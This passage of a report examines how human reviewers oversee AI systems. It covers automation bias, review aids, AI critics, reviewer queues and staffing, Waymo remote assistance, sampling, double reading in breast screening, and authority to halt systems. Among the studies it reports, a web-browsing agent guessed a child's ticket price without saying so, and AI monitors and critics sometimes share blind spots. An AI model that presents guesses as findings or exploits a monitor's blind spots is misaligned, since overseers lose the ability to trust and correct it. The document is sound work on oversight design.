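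The clearest field evidence that people can catch faulty scores comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether a report needs investigation. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that staff had other information about the family, including the caller's account.

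This does not prove that the staff made better decisions than a working score would have. But a fault raises r, sometimes suddenly, which makes the break-even condition easier to meet. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in a normal month can therefore still be valuable when the system breaks.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A deployer can have good reasons to keep human reviewers even if they don't improve average accuracy. One is **contestability**, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. For example, a person refused a loan may know that the bank has confused their records with someone else's, and they need a reviewer who will listen and has the authority to change the decision.

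Contestability lets a reviewer check only the decisions that people appeal. Errors are more common among these because someone has given a reason to suspect a mistake. If 40% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions raises accuracy on those cases by 13 percentage points. The same reviewer lowered accuracy by half a point when checking every decision. However, appeals miss some errors because people rarely challenge mistakes in their favour, and some people who are wrongly refused don't know they can appeal or don't have the time.

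Another reason is **legitimacy**. Many people think that only a person who can be questioned about a decision should be able to take away someone's liberty. Algorithms also contain value judgments. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* points out that someone has to choose what an algorithm predicts and how to measure its accuracy. A judge may reasonably care about something the developer left out.

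But human discretion can also make decisions less legitimate. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so judges who overrode the algorithm for other reasons exceeded their authority. *Man and machine* reports evidence that Black people received longer sentences when judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations, possibly because of racial bias. A reviewer who approves everything adds little legitimacy, since nobody has really considered the case.

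The remaining reason to add a reviewer is to catch rare catastrophic errors, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose one output in 10,000 would cause a loss of $1 million, and a reviewer would stop a fifth of these. This would prevent an average loss of $20 per output. If review costs $4 per output and the reviewer spoils 5% of correct answers at a cost of $50 each, the total cost is about $6.50 per output. Review therefore pays for itself even if the reviewer fixes no ordinary errors.

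This argument's weak point is its assumption that the reviewer stops one in five of these errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused an even smaller share of dangerous commands. The deployer also cannot easily check the assumption, because a trial of 1,000 ordinary cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. A fixed limit on what the system can do may prevent the same loss more cheaply.

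## What helps a reviewer catch errors?

Review improves a result only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, so a deployer has to judge any review aid by its effect on both. Some aids make people better at telling wrong answers from right ones, while others only make them more suspicious of every answer.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own can anchor on it, meaning that their judgment shifts towards it. Requiring reviewers to write down their own answer first avoids this and makes them examine the case properly.

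*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed it less often than when it appeared beside the photographs from the start. They accepted less of the wrong advice but also less of the correct advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. With an AI this accurate, correct advice outnumbers wrong advice by about 12 to one, so rejecting an extra 1% of the correct advice cancels the benefit of rejecting an extra 12% of the wrong advice.

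In the other two experiments, participants could ask for the AI's help. They followed its plain answers more when they had asked for them, but followed its advice less when they had asked for a score of how similar the faces were. Letting people request advice therefore does not reliably make them more critical of it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing doctors an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own, in a trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least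 as well as either group, so deferring to it usually helped. Its advice contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects doctors from bad advice.

Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI answered first. That difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure.

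In the trial, the AI's analysis was also not fully independent of the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same kind of influence. A deployer who wants an independent second opinion should send the AI only the case, since an instruction to ignore the reviewer's answer may not work.

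### Enforced pauses and questions

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt a quick decision to make someone think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It cites an experiment in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations. People often found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

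An AI can also explain only part of its suggestion and leave the reviewer to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct short texts. An AI suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

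Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect, but it does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias or left physicians tired of alerts.

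Much of this research tests single decisions, while someone supervising an AI agent may answer a hundred approval prompts a day. A ten-second pause on each would add about 17 minutes a day, and people would probably learn to wait without reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction at strategic points instead. For example, a deployer could require a written reason only before an agent deletes data or sends money.

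### Displayed confidence

A confidence display can help reviewers find the answers that need a closer look only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is higher. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the model's confidence rose as its conversations with patients went on but had no detectable relationship with whether its diagnosis was right.

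In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, run from Lahore, half of the 72 physicians saw warnings produced by other models beside ChatGPT's partly flawed advice. When these physicians opened the advice, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a score and a coloured light for that case. The score was averaged across three language models from different families. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

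The warned group had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three of the six cases were flawed, and if the whole advantage came from those, it was about 15 points on them. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it cannot show which one helped.

The lights would also be less informative in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Suppose a light turned red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the trial, 89% of red lights would point to a real error, but if only 5% of answers were wrong, about 30% would, and physicians might start to ignore the lights. The planted errors may have been easier for other models to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

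A system can also hide answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Hiding unreliable predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present, possibly because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

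An AI's confidence can also be used to decide whether the AI or a person judges each case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker and human raters judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

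Showing people the same confidence figure misled them. On the 280 uncertain sentences, raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the display showed that its confidence was low.

### Why explanations persuade people of wrong answers too

An explanation should help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer. It is evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would be harder to explain convincingly, but a language model can write a plausible argument for either side. When Jain and colleagues had their AI give raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not, the raters did no better than people without help.

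Reviewers can also treat the presence of support as proof. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took citations as a sign of accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how strongly physicians responded to citations. With a language model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources it cited supported its answer:

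| | No cited source seemed to support the AI | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to the AI's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the AI's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians rejected almost all wrong answers that came without supporting sources but accepted most of those that came with them. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

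Across many experiments, explaining the AI's answers makes little difference. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles and found that explanations added only a small gain over showing the AI's answer alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation had no significant effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone.

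Explanations help reviewers catch errors when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If an AI gives March as a contract's end date and quotes the clause, a reviewer can confirm it in seconds, but a diagnosis is rarely that easy to check.

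Jain and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, and the best was a list of search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

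The search results and quotations were the only assistance that helped raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. When raters who saw the search results and quotations handled the uncertain sentences and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were working alone.

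Format can matter in some tasks, despite Haag's average. HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the LLM showed step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format they knew well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Showing what an agent did

An agent's explanation is usually a record of its steps, with screenshots and summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on how to present that record.

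In the first study, with the pizza orders and aquarium passes, participants found the web-browsing agent's ordinary record long and repetitive. When the agent could not find the aquarium's price for a child's ticket, it usually estimated it. This happened in six attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study tested three kinds of summary for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

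| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right kind of website, but not whether it misread the page. The comparison between summaries is rough because each was used for different tasks.

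For the third study, the researchers built a new screen that marked each requirement in the specification with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking on it led to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 seconds with the old one. But accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

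When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks may have contributed to this difference, because the new screen ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy. Still, it shows why a deployer should not judge a review screen by how quickly people use it or how sure they feel.

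### Training on known errors

Reviewers can practise on cases with known errors and then be shown what they missed. This is more specific than general lessons about AI, which are not enough. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had 20 hours of training and still accepted planted errors.

The closest test is the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed nearly twice as large a share of silent defects after seeing their results, though practice may have helped. They also became better at interpreting evidence. When their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 out of 5 before and 4.09 after), so seeing the results did not make them doubt their own work.

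Jain and colleagues' unaided raters also improved without a training programme, from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third, but weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. Training takes staff time and needs realistic errors to practise on, and reviewers who learn to expect errors may also reject sound work more often.

### Tests that target a particular fault

A check provides evidence only if a faulty output would probably fail it. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs contain a certain defect. Rerunning an example that works with or without the defect leaves the chance at 10%. If a different test would fail 90% of the defective programs and none of the sound ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1%:

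(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

To design a test that can reveal an error, a reviewer has to think of a possible fault and choose a case where that fault would change the output. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, as the task required. When the participant tested this, the program failed.

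In that experiment, targeted checks exposed 26 of the 28 silent defects that participants fixed, and tasks with a fix took about five minutes longer. Better programmers may have both designed better checks and been better at repairs, so the checks may not fully explain the fixes. An agent can write the tests, but the reviewer still has to know what they cover. If the reviewer just asks the agent to "check the code", the system that made the mistake also decides what to test.

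### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's output and points out possible errors. It doesn't get tired, and it can find a large share of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found that combining models helped, with the best model catching 71.6% of errors and all the models together catching 83.3%. It also found that people and AI reviewers tend to raise different issues. AI reviewers are suited to listing concrete problems, while people provide most of the higher-level judgments.

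Combining critics also increases the number of false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If five critics each wrongly flag 5% of sound passages, and do so independently, together they will flag 23% of those passages, and someone has to read every flag. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, but the adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than the adopted human ones.

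A greater danger is that the critic shares the system's blind spots, because models often learn from similar data and, as Kelly and colleagues found, tend to fail on the same prompts. A critic built on the same model as the system may accept a false assumption for the same reason the system made it. Litvak's results suggest that the systems shared a blind spot for omissions, since all seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

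Suppose a person alone catches 40% of a system's errors, and a critic catches 70% of planted ones. If their misses are unrelated, the two together catch 82%. But if half of the system's real errors come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares, the critic may catch only 35%. A reviewer who looks only at what the critic flags would then catch fewer errors than the 40% a person catches alone.

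There is much less evidence that human reviewers working with an AI critic outperform the critic alone. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the AI critic CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI criticised both its own reasoning and the doctor's, and the doctors still did not outperform it.

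A deployer can reduce the risk by using a critic from a different model family, testing it on errors the system has made, and having people look for omissions before they read the critic's list. The test on real errors is the most important because a different developer's model may still make the same mistakes.

### Which aids have the best evidence?

This ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each aid improves decisions, and the size of the improvement plays no part in it.

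| Aid | Evidence | Main cost | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and quotations without the AI's verdict | Moderate: a large experiment on fact-checking, supported by five studies of when explanations help | Time to read them | Checking is easier than doing the task, and reviewers are not already skilled at it |
| Answering first | Moderate for accepting fewer wrong answers, but no gain in overall accuracy | More correct advice rejected, and perhaps a minute or more per case | Accepting a wrong answer costs much more than rejecting a right one, and the AI does not see the reviewer's answer |
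| Enforced pauses and questions | Mixed: several successes and some failures | Frustration and alert fatigue | Decisions are few and important |
| Confidence signals | Limited: one randomised trial with 72 physicians, and contrary results elsewhere | False alarms when errors are rare | Confidence tracks accuracy on the deployer's own cases |
| AI critics | Good for finding planted errors, weak for improving human review | Reading false alarms | The critic makes different mistakes from the system, and people also check what it does not flag |
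| Tests for a particular fault | Weak: one small experiment that did not assign the tests at random | Several minutes per task | The reviewer can name a likely fault and knows the right result |
| Training on known errors | Weak: one before-and-after comparison | Staff time and realistic cases | Reviewers quickly learn what they missed |
| Redesigned agent records | Weak: faster review in a study of 12 people, with no more errors caught | False confidence | The screen does not present the agent's own claims as verified |
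| Explanations with the AI's verdict | Good evidence that they usually add little | More wrong answers accepted | The reviewer can check the explanation quickly |

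## How should an organisation staff, divide and test its oversight?

Most of these aids take time, which an overseer with too many agents to supervise doesn't have. An organisation therefore needs to know how much its people can review before deciding what they should review.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Suppose an AI agent runs for 20 minutes before it needs a person, and each review takes 4 minutes. The agent then uses 4 minutes of the reviewer's time in every 24. If T is the time an agent runs unattended and S is the time a review takes, the most agents one person can supervise is

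N = (T + S) / S = 24 / 4 = 6

One reviewer can handle six agents only if requests arrive exactly 4 minutes apart, every review takes exactly 4 minutes and the reviewer never takes a break. In practice, several agents will sometimes need a review at once, and at other times none will. The reviewer can't use idle minutes for requests that haven't arrived yet, so a queue forms even when there is enough time on average.

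A simple model from queueing theory gives the length of the wait. It assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive at random from a large pool of agents, and that some reviews take much longer than others. If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = S × u / (1 − u)

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait for a 4-minute review |
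|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 75% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

At 90% the reviewer handles only a fifth more requests than at 75%, but each request waits three times as long.

If agents stop until someone answers, the wait only delays their work, but if they keep working, an error can continue for 36 minutes before anyone looks at it. Approvals can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues point out that combining controls is safe only if each step uses the same version that the previous step checked. If an agent changes a program while its request is in the queue, the reviewer may approve one version and the agent may release another.

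The formula overstates the wait when there are only a few agents and each stops work until its request is answered, because six agents can't form a long queue. With the same random variation, each of the six would wait about 6 minutes per request, and together they would do about as much work as five agents that never had to wait.

The easiest way for a reviewer to clear a queue is to read less carefully. If a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time cut each review from 4 minutes to 2, the average wait would fall from 36 minutes to less than 2. A manager who tracked only waiting times would see the shorter wait but not the less careful reading.

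Sharing a queue is safer. If two reviewers share one and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait falls to 17 minutes. A reviewer working alone has to be free half the time to bring the average wait down to about 4 minutes. They can use that time for work that can wait, such as checking a sample of finished cases.

### Supervision ratios in practice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, a supervision ratio of one person to 43 cars. The assistants answer requests for help from the cars rather than each watching 43 at once, and a car can reject their advice. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride.

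These figures do not show how busy the assistants are. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

A staffing ratio that works on a normal day can fail when many systems need help for the same reason. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo eventually paused the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune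 (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software.

The queueing formula assumes that requests are unrelated, so it does not cover a day when one fault causes many requests at once. If a broken login service made 100 agents ask for help at the same time, a single reviewer who spent 4 minutes on each request would take more than six and a half hours to reach the last one. Hiring enough reviewers for that day would cost more than letting one reviewer answer all 100 identical requests with a single decision, or reducing the number of requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about power cuts.

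Most deployed agents in a 2025 survey of agent builders had much less freedom than a driverless taxi. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 86 systems in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The paper also studied 20 systems in depth. Fifteen of them could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches, where a 36-minute queue would do little harm. The data are from April to November 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not describe agents in general or those in use now.

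How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the systems had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule determined which verdicts were accepted and which went to a clinician. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule that would make 76% of the final verdicts correct, then tested it on new cases.

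| | Correct without review | Share of audits a clinician had to review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review, presumably because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong. The extra review has an even larger effect on waiting times. A clinician who was busy 68% of the time with Sonnet 5's audits would be busy 90% of the time with GPT-5.4's. If each review took 4 minutes, the average wait would rise from 8.5 minutes to 36.

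Both shares are higher than a simple calculation would give. A clinician who never made mistakes could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76% by checking about 12% of its audits at random. The test may call for more review because it requires statistical confidence that a system meets the target, or because it includes a model of the human reviewer. An organisation should therefore repeat the test with its own cases and reviewers before it hires anyone.

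### Deciding what people should review

Reviewing every decision takes a lot of staff time. If each review took 4 minutes, an online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month would need 667 hours of review, or about four full-time people doing nothing else. Under the shop's earlier plan, only the 1,000 large refunds, which are costly and hard to reverse, need staff approval, and staff check a random 300 of the small ones afterwards. That takes 87 hours a month, about half of one person's time.

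The random sample measures the error rate but prevents little harm. If the agent makes 90 wrong payments among the small refunds, the sample will contain about three of them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that people whose cases nobody samples may have no remedy, and that errors affecting one group can go unnoticed.

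Suppose 2% of the small requests come from customers who paid with gift cards, and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong. A random sample of 300 small requests would include about six of these and have a 30% chance of containing none of these errors. Adding 50 randomly chosen gift-card requests would almost certainly reveal the problem.

The EDPS recommends checking samples that cover different groups, and checking more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation should still choose part of its sample purely at random. Otherwise it will learn only about the cases it already suspected.

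Software can also screen every case and pass only some to people, as the automated check in Anthropic's study could do with an agent's commands. But people who see only flagged cases will never notice the ones the software missed, though they will notice its false alarms, so they need to check some unflagged cases too.

Reviewers also need to know that selective checking is their job. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of grading student tests had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they wanted to focus on a subset, such as answers with no points or full points, or students just below the pass mark. One suggested starting with the grades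 the AI was least confident about.

When the groups designed their own screens, two of the four left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it encouraged people to grade everything again. Leaving it out makes sense if the job is to find patterns of error, but it would be dangerous where each decision needs approval. The workshops did not measure how many wrong grades people found, so they are evidence of what overseers want, but not of whether it works.

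### When does a second reader help?

A second reader doubles the cost of review, and how much it helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues express this as

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose each reader, working alone, catches 80 of 100 errors. The first reader then leaves 20 for the second to find:

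| Share of the first reader's misses that the second also misses | Errors caught together |
|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated errors) | 96 |
| 60% (partly shared) | 88 |
| 100% (fully shared) | 80 |

The second reader is equally accurate in every row, so an organisation can't tell from individual scores whether a second reader is worth paying for. It has to test both readers on the same errors and count how many of the first reader's misses the second catches.

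Readers tend to share errors when they see the same incomplete information or the same AI advice, and may also do so when the second reader knows the first one's decision. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review keeps the first decision from influencing the second. Breast screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm is sequential, because the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

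Separate sources of evidence can matter more than the number of reviewers. Wang and colleagues cite a study of automated monitors that approve payments. A rule that counted how many independent sources supported a payment blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. The two rules were equally safe. A second reviewer who reads the same summary as the first adds less than one who looks up the original invoice.

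A second reader can also make the first less careful, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. If each reader relies on the other and catches only 60% of errors, together they catch 84% even if their misses are unrelated, which is only slightly more than the 80% one careful reader would catch alone.

Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, as do two AI critics, and someone has to settle the disagreements. At Karolinska, two radiologists discuss every scan that either reader flags.

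### Letting AI decide which scans get two readers

The best evidence for dividing review in this way comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. In one group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the other group, two radiologists, the usual number in Sweden, read every mammogram without AI.

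Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women, and Sánchez summarises the earlier analyses:

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
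| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that only about one scan in ten had two readers.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). They were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that the readers missed. The interval cancer rate was lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance: the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, nevertheless has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval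 cancer rate, and it did.

The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have harmed the patient, and the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The software both helped with detection and changed how readers were assigned, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

Still, an organisation can learn from how the trial used its radiologists. At least one radiologist read each scan, and a second read those most likely to show cancer. The researchers also followed the women long enough to find cancers that screening had missed, whereas few deployers follow up the cases their software clears.

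A software update can change who gets a second reader. In the study that compared versions of the software, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, which assigns two readers to a score of 10, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the newer one would not have sent more of those to two readers.

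Other ways of using AI in double reading have also worked. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found. The review advises against averaging such trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

### Who may stop the system?

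Overseers can have the authority to override a system and still be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

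Targets can also weaken human review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check the notices. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. At the refund shop, any reviewer could pause the agent without asking anyone, but only a manager who had read the reviewer's reasons could restart it. A needless pause delays some refunds by an hour, while a careless restart could repeat the error on every request in the queue.

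The agent also needs a safe state to stop in. Several driverless-car companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they can't contact a remote assistant in time. The refund agent would be in a safe state once it had finished or cancelled the current payment and couldn't start another.

A state that is safe for one system may be unsafe when hundreds enter it at once. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked others. Staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. An organisation with many agents needs a similar plan for stopping them all and restarting them in order.

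The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. It could pass a large refund request to a second reviewer after an hour and to a manager after a day, and hold the payment until someone decides. If the agent instead went ahead when nobody answered, a long queue would mean that large refunds were paid without review when the staff were busiest.

A human overseer can also be wrong. US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although Waymo had said that its cars can reject such advice. Where a fixed rule can prevent the harm, such as never paying more than the price of an order, the system should enforce it even if an overseer instructs otherwise.

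Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system without being punished for it. The EDPS argues that people can exercise real control only if they do not fear open or unspoken consequences for an override. A manager should judge a halt by what the overseer knew at the time. In the earlier booking example, an engineer who checks every alarm finds nothing about 11 times out of 12, but the checks are still worth making. If the company counted each fruitless check against the engineer, the engineer would soon start ignoring alarms.

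A formal promise may not be enough, since overseers also notice what their employer wants. The EDPS cites research with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### Testing overseers with seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors to test whether its overseers catch them. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional threat, such as a weapon, to the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep overseers alert, but gives no figures on how many threats screeners catch or whether the practice improves their performance.

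The number of seeded errors needed depends on how precisely the organisation wants to know the hit rate. If h is the true hit rate and d is the margin of error, then for 95% confidence

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / d²

The organisation doesn't know h in advance, so it should use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of ten percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96.

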